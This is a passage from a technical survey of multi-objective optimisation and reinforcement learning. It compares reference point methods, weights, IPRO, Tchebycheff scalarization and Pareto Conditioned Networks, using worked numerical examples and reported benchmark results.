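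The minimum also has a weakness when there are three or more attributes. Suppose the user also asks for 9 points of humour, and all four responses score 0 for it. For the reference point (4, 4, 9), the worst difference is −9 for every response, so the first term no longer distinguishes them. The ranking then depends on the ε term, which is a plain sum. A and C get −9.07 and B gets −9.09. Because one target is out of reach, the responses are again ranked by a weighted sum, and B ranks below both extremes even though it matches the other two levels exactly.

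In *The Reference Point Method with Lexicographic Min-Ordering of Individual Achievements*, Ogryczak shows this fault with an example that has six criteria, one of which has the same poor value for every option. He fixes it by comparing the worst differences first, then the second worst if those tie, and so on. With humour at −9 for every candidate, B's next worst difference is 0 and A's is −4, so B wins again. Ogryczak proves that this version still returns only efficient outcomes and can still reach all of them. It seems the safer choice for language models, because a user may well ask for something that no candidate provides.

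### Do the scales bring weights back?

A level is easy to convert from one scale to another, but comparisons of shortfalls also depend on the scales. For the request (5, 8), B's worst shortfall is 4 points of brevity and C's is 5 points of detail, so the prototype selects B. If the rater marks brevity out of 20, the request becomes (5, 16) and B's shortfall doubles to 8 while C's stays at 5, so the prototype selects C. Doubling the brevity scale has the same effect as doubling a weight, and critics have argued that choosing the scales therefore amounts to choosing weights.

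Wierzbicki, in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, calls this equivalence a mistake. He agrees that somebody has to choose reasonable ranges, but says that this is part of any measurement and does not commit the user to a rate of exchange between objectives. In the example, dividing each difference by the attribute's range makes B win on either scale. He adds that once the user has settled on an outcome, the program can calculate weights as information about the trade-off near it. For linear problems, *Relating reference points and weights in multiple objective linear programming* shows that quantities produced while solving the reference point problem equal the weights that would have led a weighted sum to the same solution.

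His reply is right about which outcomes can be reached but less convincing about what happens when the outcome differs from the requested levels. If the user asks for (4, 4), the program returns B on any scale, because B meets both levels and every other response falls short on at least one. Scales cannot make an efficient outcome unreachable, at least while ε is small enough. But they do affect how the program divides a shortfall or surplus between the attributes, so choosing an attribute's range also affects how much importance it gets.

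Kaliszewski takes the objection further in *Weight versus reference point multiple criteria decision making methods*. He shows that if the aspiration point stays fixed just beyond the ideal point and the user moves only the reservation point, the method is technically the same as one with weights. The weights multiply each option's shortfalls from the fixed point, and the program picks the option whose largest product is smallest, instead of comparing sums. With the fixed point at (10, 10), B wins for any weight on detail between 0.375 and 0.625. Weights can therefore select B, and the limit described in the first section comes from the weighted sum. A user who prefers weights could set them and have the program apply an achievement function. Kaliszewski still regards the two methods as different ways of making decisions, and finds no decisive evidence about which suits people better.

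Many reference point methods still include explicit weights. *A classification of the weighting schemes in reference point procedures* (2009) compares nine schemes and separates those that only normalise the scales from those that express a preference, set either by the method or by the user. The effect of preferential weights reverses depending on whether the target is feasible. Suppose the model can mix A and C, so that every point on the line between them is attainable, and differences in detail count double. For the target (6, 6), which is out of reach, optimising the worst weighted difference gives about (5.3, 4.7). The user gets more detail than brevity because the shortfall on detail is half the shortfall on brevity. For (3, 3), which is feasible, the same weights give about (4.3, 5.7). The user now gets less detail than brevity because the surplus on detail is half the surplus on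 brevity.

*A two-slope achievement scalarizing function for interactive multiobjective optimization* (2012) uses two weight vectors, one for achievable reference points and one for unachievable ones. The function applies the right vector without first testing whether the reference point is achievable. The paper also argues on psychological grounds that people react differently to a target they can beat and one they cannot reach, so their priorities may differ between the two cases.

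### Letting the reference point vary

In all these methods, the user supplies one reference point at a time. In a typical session, as Ceyhan describes it, the user then accepts the result or revises the levels. With De Castro's bivariate functions, the user, or a group of users, can supply a set of reference points, and the program searches for the best combination of a reference point and an outcome. His worked example has two objectives to minimise and three reference points. The best achievable values for the three points are 2.0, 0.35 and 1.21. Lower is better in his version, so the program selects the second reference point and its outcome. He presents the chosen point as the rational aspiration to hold, which could help people who disagree or are unsure what to ask for.

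In the four-response example, suppose one person asks for (6, 6) and another for (10, 1). Response B gives the first request its best value, −2.04, and response A gives the second its best value, −1.01. The program selects (10, 1), the request closer to being met, and returns A. The rule therefore favors modest requests. If a third person asked for (3, 3), the program would select that request, with a value of 1.02. One of de Castro's theorems requires every reference point in the set to be at least as good as some efficient outcome, which would exclude (3, 3). Checking that condition requires some knowledge of the Pareto front, which people who are unsure what to ask for may not have.

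## Training a policy to serve any reference point

An achievement function can rank four listed responses immediately, but a policy must be trained and tested before its scores are known. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the policy to raise the function's value, using the policy's expected return on each objective in place of a response's scores.

At any moment in training, the function acts like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the policy's current average scores. Suppose the reference point is (4, 4) and the policy averages 6 for detail and 2 for brevity. Brevity is furthest behind its reference level, so with ε = 0.01 an extra point of brevity raises the function by 1.01, while an extra point of detail raises it by only 0.01. If brevity overtakes detail, the two weights swap.

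Each such training run produces a policy for one reference point. Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), an algorithm by Röpke and colleagues, repeats the training with reference points that it selects, until its policies cover the whole Pareto front to within a chosen tolerance.

### Searching the front one query at a time

IPRO starts with a box that contains every efficient outcome. The upper corner is the ideal point, which takes one ordinary training run per objective to find. The lower corner must be no better than the nadir point on any objective. IPRO minimises each objective separately and uses the minimums as the lower corner, which can make the box larger than necessary but never too small.

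IPRO then passes a reference point to a Pareto oracle, which searches for an efficient policy that scores above the reference point on every objective and either returns one or reports that none exists. If the oracle returns a policy, IPRO can ignore any outcome worse than that policy's, and can rule out any outcome better than it on every objective because the policy is efficient. If the oracle finds none, IPRO can rule out every outcome above the reference point on every objective.

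In the four-response example, if each policy always gives the same response, the search takes three queries. It begins with A and C, which IPRO found while locating the ideal point.

| Query | Reference point | Result | Where an efficient outcome could still be | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A and C known | Detail 0–10 and brevity 0–10 | 10 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | B | Detail 0–4 and brevity 4–10, or detail 4–10 and brevity 0–4 | 4 |
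| 2 | (4, 0) | None | Detail 0–4 and brevity 4–10 | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | None | Nowhere | 0 |

The second query fails because A, the only response with more than 4 for detail, has no brevity at all.

IPRO takes each new reference point from the lower corners of the remaining regions and calculates its error bound from the upper corners. After the first query, the upper corners are (4, 10) and (10, 4). The known outcome nearest to (4, 10) is C, which has the same brevity and 4 points less detail. A is equally close to (10, 4). Any efficient outcome not yet found is therefore within 4 points of a known one on both attributes. The bound never rises, so a user can stop the search early and know how much it might have missed.

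The tolerance also limits the number of queries. For each objective, let k be the width of the box divided by the tolerance, rounded up. With d objectives, IPRO needs at most

k₁ × … × k_d − (k₁ − 1) × … × (k_d − 1)

queries, which for two objectives simplifies to k₁ + k₂ − 1. If the box is 10 points wide in both directions and the tolerance is 1, the limit is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. Halving the tolerance raises it to 39. The formula comes from dividing the box into a grid and counting the squares along the top and right edges, since in the worst case each of them contains an efficient outcome. Extra objectives cost far more than extra precision. At a tolerance of 1, the limit is 271 for three objectives and 3,439 for four, and each query may need its own training run.

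These guarantees assume the oracle never makes a mistake, but a learning algorithm can easily miss a policy that exists. IPRO corrects some of these errors. If a later query returns an outcome in a region that IPRO ruled out, the algorithm goes back to the earlier query that must have wrongly failed, inserts the new outcome there and replays the later results. An error that no later result contradicts stays in the front.

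### What the oracle has to solve

Röpke and colleagues describe two kinds of oracle, which differ in ε. A weak oracle sets ε to 0, so the sign of the result reliably shows whether any policy meets the reference point, but the policy it returns may be only weakly efficient. An approximate oracle uses a positive ε, so its policy is efficient but may fall just short of the reference point. Raising the reference point by a large enough tolerance prevents the shortfall, but the oracle then overlooks policies that beat the original levels by less than the tolerance. The smallest safe tolerance is hard to calculate, so they suggest leaving the reference point unchanged in practice.

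An approximate oracle can also work without an achievement function, by treating the levels as floors and maximising the sum of the objectives among policies that meet them. The result is efficient, because any policy that dominated it would also meet the floors and have a higher sum. IPRO can use either version, but they behave differently when the requested levels are too high for any policy to meet. For the request (6, 6), the version with floors returns no policy, while the achievement function selects B.

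How hard these problems are depends on whether the policy may randomise. In the finite problems that Lu and colleagues studied, the expected returns of stochastic policies form a convex set. The achievement function is concave, so maximising it over this set is a convex problem, in which every local optimum is global. If the states, actions and transition probabilities are all known, the version with floors can be solved in polynomial time. Because the number of queries is also limited, IPRO can then approximate the whole front in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives.

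Deterministic policies lack this structure because a blend of two of them is usually not deterministic. Memory lets them achieve more returns. Röpke and colleagues describe an agent that can collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3), and returns to the same state either way. Without memory, a deterministic agent must always collect or always deliver. If a reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier, its return is (30, 0) or (0, 30). An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and get about (15.8, 14.2), so a reference point of (10, 10) becomes feasible. But finding a deterministic policy with memory that beats a given reference point is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

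### One network for every reference point

For deterministic policies, Röpke and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning as an imperfect oracle. They adapt three standard algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. They give the agent memory by adding the total reward it has collected so far to its observations.

The networks used with IPRO take the reference point as an extra input, because training a new network for every query would waste most of what the previous one had learned. A network first trains on randomly chosen reference points, then trains further on each one that IPRO selects. During the first stage, experience gathered for one reference point also updates the network for others. A2C and PPO need a correction for this, because they normally learn only from actions that their current policy has chosen.

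A user could give such a network a reference point directly, so of these methods it comes closest to a policy that serves any request. The experiments measure the fronts that IPRO assembles after further training, not how well the network handles a new reference point on the first attempt.

### Where weights did better

Röpke and colleagues ran IPRO on three tasks, with five random seeds each. Deep Sea Treasure has efficient outcomes in dents in its Pareto front. In Minecart, an agent collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, and the designers intended the front to be convex. In MO-Reacher, an agent tries to keep an arm close to four balls at once, and the front is mostly convex. They compared IPRO with Pareto Conditioned Networks, which take a desired return as an input, and with GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, which take weights.

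The table gives the ε distance, which is a different quantity from the ε in the achievement function. It is the largest distance from any point on the front to the nearest point the method found, so lower is better. The units differ between tasks.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 5.75 ± 1.22 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.54 ± 0.11 | 2.84 ± 0.39 |
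| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.11 ± 0.01 | 15.02 ± 1.42 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.67 ± 0.2 | 18.95 ± 1.76 |
| GPI-LS (weights) | 5.2 ± 2.71 | 0.42 ± 0.0 | 8.5 ± 0.12 |
| Envelope Q-learning (weights) | 28.6 ± 46.77 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 11.41 ± 0.62 |

The weight-based methods did worst on Deep Sea Treasure, as expected from the geometry, and best on Minecart. On MO-Reacher, IPRO came closest when it used A2C or PPO, but both weight-based methods beat it when it used DQN. MO-Reacher's front is mostly convex, which should suit weights, so the weight-based methods' larger distances there probably reflect how well each algorithm learned rather than which points it could reach in principle.

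The Minecart result also depends on the measure. Röpke and colleagues generated many possible user preferences and calculated the largest loss in utility, under any of them, from choosing from a method's front instead of the best known front. By that measure, IPRO with A2C or PPO beat every other method on Minecart. The generated preferences lean towards risk aversion, which may favour balanced outcomes, and the best known front is an estimate that combines the results of all the methods. IPRO generally needs more training experience than its competitors because it learns one policy at a time.

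A user who wants a single policy does not need the whole front. In *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (Speziali, Röpke and colleagues, 2026), the user names the objective to improve, and the method chooses the next reference point accordingly. On a walking route in Amsterdam, with an exact search as the oracle, each new route took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to compute all seven efficient routes. Weights could also have selected any of the seven, because the front has no dents. As the number of road crossings falls from eight to two, each crossing avoided adds more distance than the one before (6, 12, 17, 100, 225 and 407 metres).

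### Averages or single answers

IPRO applies the achievement function to a policy's average scores. For a language model, this can defeat the purpose of asking for (4, 4). The coin toss between A and C averages (5, 5) and gets a value of 1.02, while always giving B gets 0, so training would favour the coin toss. If the trainer instead computes the function for each response and then averages the results, the coin toss gets −3.98 and B still gets 0, so training would favour B.

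A KL penalty does not remove this distinction. The smallest of several differences equals their lowest weighted average over all weight vectors that sum to 1. By a standard minimax theorem, some weight vector therefore also produces the best penalised policy for a function of the averages, apart from a slight change in the penalty caused by ε. Using a reference point here selects the weights but does not produce a new policy. Scoring each response does produce one, because achievement values then replace weighted totals in the formula for the penalised policy. The table shows both results for the request (4, 4), with β = 1.

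| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average detail and brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 4.70 each |
| Function applied to the averages | 47.1% | 4.2% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 4.93 each |
| Function applied to each response | 4.9% | 66.2% | 4.9% | 23.9% | 3.86 each |

The last policy would rank below the untrained model on average score alone, even though nine in ten of the policy's answers are B or D.

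Floors on average scores have the same limitation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) maximises helpfulness subject to a safety constraint. It proves that the best policy reweights the original model by a net reward in which one number sets how much safety counts, so finding the policy reduces to finding that number. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximises one reward subject to thresholds on others during generation, without retraining. Its constraints are linear in the policy's probabilities, so they apply to expected scores and cannot guarantee that any single answer meets the thresholds.

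### Neural networks trained on the largest shortfall

Machine-learning papers usually train on the version Kaliszewski discussed, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from a fixed point, and call it Tchebycheff scalarization. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the fixed point is usually the ideal point and that the function's sharp corners slow training, so a tenfold reduction in error can take a hundred times as many steps. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, add that only the worst objective provides a training signal, which jumps when a different objective becomes the worst.

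A common remedy is to replace the largest shortfall with μ log Σ exp(shortfall/μ). When μ is small, this is close to the largest shortfall. As μ grows, it approaches a weighted sum, and points in dents become unreachable again. For the request (10, 10), with both weights at 1, the smoothed function selects B if μ is below about 12 and A or C if μ is above it. Murillo-González and colleagues trained robots with a controller that lowers μ over time and raises it when the objectives pull the network in conflicting directions. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as an input, the smoothed function was the most robust choice on fronts with deep dents.

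Results for language models are mixed. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining objectives when training small models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, smoothed Tchebycheff training ended at about 44% accuracy in one run, while a weighted sum averaged about 36% over three runs. But the Tchebycheff model's accuracy had fallen at least 10 percentage points from its peak, and its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 42%. On a newer Qwen model, the weighted sum was the only method that sacrificed accuracy to improve the other objectives.

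As of December 2026, no published language or image model appears to have been trained on an achievement function with a user-set reference point. The nearest match is *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025). They train small routing networks, which choose how to combine specialised add-ons to a language model, on a Tchebycheff objective that contains a reference point, but the user supplies only weights. They chose this objective to reach dents in the front, but describe their two-objective fronts as convex, so those results do not show whether the objective was necessary.

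Other recent work also keeps weights as the input. The language model in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes a weight vector and learns to maximise the weighted sum. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) steers a generator of crystal structures. It lists achievement functions as compatible with its method but treats them as another way to trace the front by changing weights.

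Only a small step seems to be missing before one policy can serve any reference point. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) train one network to serve every weight vector under the smoothed function. They prove that, in finite problems with stochastic policies, each vector of positive weights has exactly one best outcome, which changes gradually as the weights change. Such a network would accept levels if they were first converted to weights. If the fixed point is (10, 10) and the user asks for (7, 3), the weights should be proportional to 1/(10 − 7) and 1/(10 − 3), which gives 0.7 and 0.3. These weights make the two weighted shortfalls equal at the requested levels, and if (7, 3) is efficient, the unsmoothed function selects it exactly.

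## Policies conditioned on a desired return

A policy can also learn to meet targets without maximising any function of the scores, by imitating past episodes that ended with the requested result. Researchers call this return-conditioned supervised learning. Supervised learning trains a network on inputs paired with correct outputs, and here the pairs come from the agent's own history. Each episode's actions show how to earn the total reward it received, so even a poor episode is a useful example of how to get a low score.

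*RvS* (2021) describes a family of such methods, in which the policy takes a future outcome as an input, such as a place to reach or an average reward. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), by Reymond and colleagues, take a vector with the desired total reward for each objective.

### Turning episodes into examples

PCN's network takes the current state, the desired return and the desired horizon, which is the number of steps in which to reach that return. For each available action, the network outputs a level of confidence that the action will lead to the desired return in that many steps.

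Suppose the submarine in Deep Sea Treasure makes three moves, each costing one unit of fuel, and finds a treasure worth 5. Once the episode is over, PCN adds up the rewards from each step onwards and gets three training examples:

| State | Return from here (treasure, fuel) | Steps left | Action to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, −3) | 3 | Right |
| One square right | (5, −2) | 2 | Down |
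| One square right, one down | (5, −1) | 1 | Down |

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded action. The loss is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The recorded action never changes, so PCN avoids a common source of instability in reinforcement learning, where the network is trained to match estimates that shift as it learns.

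To run the policy, the user supplies a desired return and a horizon. After each step, PCN subtracts the reward received from the desired return and reduces the horizon by one, to a minimum of 1. A request for (5, −3) becomes (5, −2) after the first move, as in the second row of the table. PCN samples actions in proportion to their probabilities during training and otherwise takes the most probable action.

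### Why points in a dent are reachable

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions in the data. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write the resulting policy as

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

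Here β(a | s) is how often the policy that produced the data chose action a in state s, P(R | s, a) is how often that choice led to return R, and P(R | s) is how often state s led to R, whichever action was chosen. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for vectors of returns.

In the four-response example, each response is a one-step episode, and the base model supplies the data. For the target (4, 4), the formula gives B a probability of 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. The other responses get 0 because they never score (4, 4). B gets this probability even though it loses to A or C under every weight vector, because training never adds the detail and brevity scores together, and the network only has to learn which actions preceded which results.

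The policy has no preference for better results. A request for (3, 3) returns D, as in goal programming, while an achievement function would return B. Reymond and colleagues avoid this by having the user choose from the efficient returns that training has found instead of naming levels freely. For (10, 10), which no episode has scored, the formula divides zero by zero. A real network still gives an output, which depends on how the network happens to generalise.

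The same applies to feasible targets that are missing from the data. If ten draws from the base model include no B, the network has no example for (4, 4). It can generalise from neighbouring examples, which works best when similar actions have similar results.

### Collecting better data

PCN therefore gathers its own data. It begins with random actions, then alternates between training the network and running new episodes with slightly higher targets. To set a target, it picks one of the non-dominated returns in its data at random, chooses one objective, and raises its desired level by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the non-dominated returns. Changing a single objective by a limited amount keeps the target close to returns already in the training data.

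Suppose the data contain A, C and D but not B. Neither A nor C dominates D, so PCN may start from D's return, (3, 3). The standard deviation of detail across the three is 4.2, so PCN might raise the desired return to (4.5, 3). If the policy then produces B, PCN records (4, 4), and B replaces D among the non-dominated returns.

PCN keeps a fixed number of episodes and selects which to discard by scoring each one on its distance from the nearest non-dominated return, with a larger penalty for episodes in crowded regions. It measures crowding by adding up the gaps between an episode's two neighbours on each objective. If PCN kept only non-dominated episodes, there might be very few early in training, and the network would then collect near-copies of them and learn little else.

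### Results

Reymond and colleagues compared PCN with two other methods for covering the whole front. Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies (MONES) learns a distribution over network parameters, and each sample from it is a policy with a different trade-off. The user has to run a sampled policy to find out what it achieves. The Radial Algorithm (RA) trains a separate policy for each weighting of the objectives.

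The table gives averages over five runs. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the discovered points dominate, measured from a fixed poor outcome, so higher is better. The ε distance (the paper's "ε-indicator") is the same measure as in the IPRO experiments, and lower is better.

| Task | Measure | PCN | MONES | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 22,845 ± 19 | 17,385 ± 6,521 | 22,437 ± 49 |
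| | ε distance | 0.04 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.22 | 0.67 ± 0.00 |
| Minecart | Hypervolume | 197.56 ± 0.70 | 123.81 ± 23.03 | 123.92 ± 0.25 |
| | ε distance | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.89 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Crossroad | Hypervolume | 539.53 ± 6.27 | 429.09 ± 27.47 | 466.02 ± 31.23 |
| | ε distance | 0.25 ± 0.17 | 0.66 ± 0.20 | 0.41 ± 0.04 |

PCN's average ε distance in Deep Sea Treasure is slightly above zero because not every run found all ten points. The figures are consistent with four perfect runs and one that was off by about 0.2. RA's hypervolume is less than 2% below PCN's even though RA found only the two extremes, because points in a concave part of the Pareto front add little volume. The ε distance and the points themselves are therefore better measures of whether a method reaches such points.

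In Minecart, the cart can carry 1.5 units of ore, and most of PCN's policies fill it with different mixtures of the two kinds. Their returns lie along a straight line, where weights give little control. In Crossroad, the agent controls traffic lights and trades the flow of cars against waiting time. PCN's points dominate those of the other two methods almost everywhere, except for a policy that never changes the lights, which all three methods found.

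Reymond and colleagues built Walkroom, a grid with two to nine dimensions, to test larger numbers of objectives. The agent has to reach an uneven border, and each step subtracts one point from the objective that matches the direction of travel. With up to four objectives, MONES matched or beat PCN on the ε distance, probably because PCN missed a few points, but PCN generally did better on hypervolume and average distance. Above four objectives, MONES did much worse than PCN. The computation RA needs grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so they could not run it with more than five.

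Neither comparison method was a strong one that takes weights as input. Terekhov and Gulcehre later tested PCN against policies of that kind. On a deterministic version of Minecart, PCN reached a hypervolume of 107, against 136 for their best policy, although PCN's average utility was slightly higher (0.30 against 0.27). PCN was behind on both measures on a robot-arm task, and it also came last on a similar task in the comparison with IPRO. PCN acts deterministically after training, and Terekhov and Gulcehre attribute part of the hypervolume gap to their own policies' use of random actions, which cover the front more densely.

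*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) points out that PCN treats all efficient trade-offs alike, including very lopsided ones, and that learning them all becomes intractable in large problems. It adapts PCN into Lorenz Conditioned Networks, which focus on trade-offs that share rewards more evenly between objectives.

### When a good result was luck

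Terekhov and Gulcehre did not test PCN on the random version of Minecart, because imitating a successful episode can fail badly when the success depended on chance.

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble pays (10, 10) one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while the safe action always pays (4, 4). If past episodes chose each half the time, the formula gives these policies:

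| Target | Chance of gambling | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 100% | (1, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 0% | (4, 4) |
| (0, 0) | 100% | (1, 1) |

Every episode that scored (10, 10) was a gamble, so the network learns to gamble when the requested return is (10, 10). The nine losing gambles for each win are recorded under (0, 0), so they don't affect how the network responds to that request. More data would only reinforce this mistake. A user who requests (10, 10) gets, on average, a quarter of the safe action's return.

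A more modest target solves the problem here, but in some cases no target does, as in this example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues. A good action returns (10, 10) with probability 0.9, and a bad action does so with probability 0.1. Otherwise, both return (0, 0). The past policy chose the good action only 10% of the time, so each action accounts for a (10, 10) return in 9% of the data (0.1 × 0.9 for the good action and 0.9 × 0.1 for the bad one). A policy conditioned on (10, 10) therefore chooses each action half the time and averages (5, 5), whereas always choosing the good action would average (9, 9). Conditioning on (0, 0), the only other return in the data, produces a worse policy.

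### When the method is reliable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far the average result can fall below the target. It applies to a single reward of between 0 and 1 per step, over H steps, and has three conditions:

- **Coverage:** from every starting state, the past policy achieved the target return with probability at least α.
- **Near determinism:** at every step, the reward and next state differ from a fixed prediction with probability at most ε.
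- **Consistency:** the target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in PCN.

The shortfall is then at most

ε (1/α + 2) H².

If nothing is random after the start, ε is 0 and the policy achieves its target exactly. In the gamble, the two scores are always equal, so we can treat them as one reward and rescale 10 to 1. A gamble differs from its usual result one time in ten, so ε is 0.1. Half the episodes gambled and a tenth of those won, so α is 0.05. The bound is 0.1 × (20 + 2) = 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 1, and the actual shortfall is 0.9. Ambitious targets are risky because returns that are rarer in the data are more likely to have come from luck, and the ratio ε/α is larger for them.

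This result assumes unlimited data. With limited data, coverage can be a problem even in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which only very high targets favour the right first move, and the past policy reaches those targets with probability below 10^(−H/2), where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is less than one episode in ten billion. Dynamic programming methods, which estimate the value of each action from the value of the states it leads to, need examples of the individual steps but not of a whole successful episode.

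Experiments also show this difference. In one navigation task, the data came from a random walk and a ring of penalties surrounded the goal. Few walks ended with a positive total reward, and none of the return-conditioned policies learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, the same methods did well, although a dynamic programming method still did better. Return-conditioned policies did best with a small set of good human demonstrations, on which one dynamic programming method was unstable.

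### Combining parts of episodes

Imitating whole episodes can also fail to combine their best parts. Suppose two recorded episodes pass through the same midpoint. The first earns (4, 0) and then (0, 1), and the second earns (1, 0) and then (0, 4). Starting like the first and finishing like the second would earn (4, 4), but no recorded episode has that total, so the training data contain no example of how to begin when the target is (4, 4).

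PCN may find such combinations by exploring, because it can try a target slightly above (4, 1) and observe the resulting return, which a policy trained only on a fixed dataset cannot do. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) solves this problem for a single reward by dropping the consistency condition. At each step, its method sets the target to the highest return that any recorded episode earned from the current state, regardless of what the agent has earned so far. The paper proves that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that keeps the target consistent.

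Extending this rule to several objectives would require a further choice of which return to target, because a set of vectors often has no highest member. The rule also does not solve the problem of luck. If it were applied literally to the gamble, it would set the target to (10, 10), the highest return on record, and lead the policy to choose the gamble.

### Removing luck from the labels

According to *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), a policy can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that an episode reached it tells us nothing about how chance events turned out. A target of (10, 10) fails this test because an episode that involves a gamble reaches it only if the gamble wins.

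ESPER relabels the data. One network sorts episodes into clusters, while a second predicts the next state from the cluster and the history. Training penalises the first network if its clusters help the second predict chance events, and rewards it if they help to predict the agent's actions. ESPER then labels each episode with the average return of its cluster and trains a return-conditioned policy as usual. In the gambling example, all episodes with a gamble would ideally form one cluster, labelled (1, 1), and all safe episodes another, labelled (4, 4).

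Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three single-reward tasks with random events, where the best possible average is 1:

| Task | Conditioned on actual return | ESPER | Dynamic programming (CQL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

With several rewards, each label could be a vector of average rewards. A target would then specify averages, which may not suit a user who needs every outcome to reach a certain level.

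*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) takes a similar approach, conditioning the policy only on what the agent can control. It proves that its policies achieve the return they are conditioned on, and reports better results than ordinary return conditioning when randomness is high. The method still cannot combine parts of different episodes.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded episodes. For this setting, Zhu, Dang and Grover built D4MORL, a dataset of 1.8 million episodes from six simulated robot tasks with two or three objectives, such as speed and saving energy (*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, 2023). They trained policies, called Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents, that take both a weight vector and a vector of desired returns as input.

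Zhu and colleagues found that asking for the highest return on every objective takes the policy outside anything in its training data. They therefore fitted a linear regression that converts the user's weights into a target return that the policy can probably meet. They fitted it only to episodes from expert policies, because weaker episodes would have set the targets too low.

The policies came close to the experts they imitated. On a running task, the experts' hypervolume was 5.79 million, and the two versions of the new policy reached 5.73 and 5.78 million. Some policies trained on deliberately degraded episodes beat the policy that had produced those episodes. Coverage mattered here too. Restricting the degraded data from the same task to a narrow range of weights cut the simpler version's hypervolume from 5.77 to 4.80 million.

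Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of giving desired returns to a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that did not receive weights as a separate input. It scored 5.59 million when given a desired return for each objective and 4.43 million when given a single weighted total. The comparison does not isolate the effect of target levels, because the researchers usually multiplied the separate returns by the weights before feeding them in.

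Newer work on the same dataset gives the target an even smaller role. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that also takes weights and a vector of returns, and can follow phrases such as "run economically". When the policy runs, the desired return is always the maximum on every objective, on a scale adjusted for the user's weights. The user therefore controls the trade-off through weights or words and never states a level. The policy outperforms earlier methods on most D4MORL tasks.

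### Planning the end of a lockdown

*Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) applies PCN to Belgium's exit from its first lockdown. The simulation runs from 1 March to the end of August 2020. From 4 May, when the lockdown ended, the policy decides each week what share of normal work, school and leisure contacts to allow. One objective is to limit hospitalisations or infections, and the other is to limit the number of social contacts people lose. Because the actions are continuous, the network outputs three numbers and trains on squared error instead of cross-entropy.

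PCN's policies dominated almost all of 100 fixed levels of restriction. For the same loss of contacts, some prevented more than 20,000 hospitalisations. The simulation has a deterministic version and a random one, so it was also used to test how well PCN handles randomness. Hypervolume barely changed (0.679 against 0.674), but the average gap between requested and achieved returns rose from 0.007 to 0.024 in normalised units. The team had added a little noise to the returns during training to discourage the network from memorising them. They also point out that the random events in this model lead to similar next states, so the policy can correct for bad luck as it goes. It could not do this in an all-or-nothing gamble.

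Some policies met their targets by lifting restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections were growing rapidly when the simulation stopped, but most of the resulting hospitalisations fell outside the period that was scored. Other policies had similar scores without doing this. Because a target constrains only what the scores measure, a user who looks only at the scores cannot tell the two kinds of policy apart.

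### Rewards after deployment

PCN subtracts each reward from the target as the episode proceeds, so unlike an ordinary policy with a single reward, it still needs the reward signal after training. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that this requirement applies to any policy whose choices depend on the rewards so far, and that earlier work had overlooked it.

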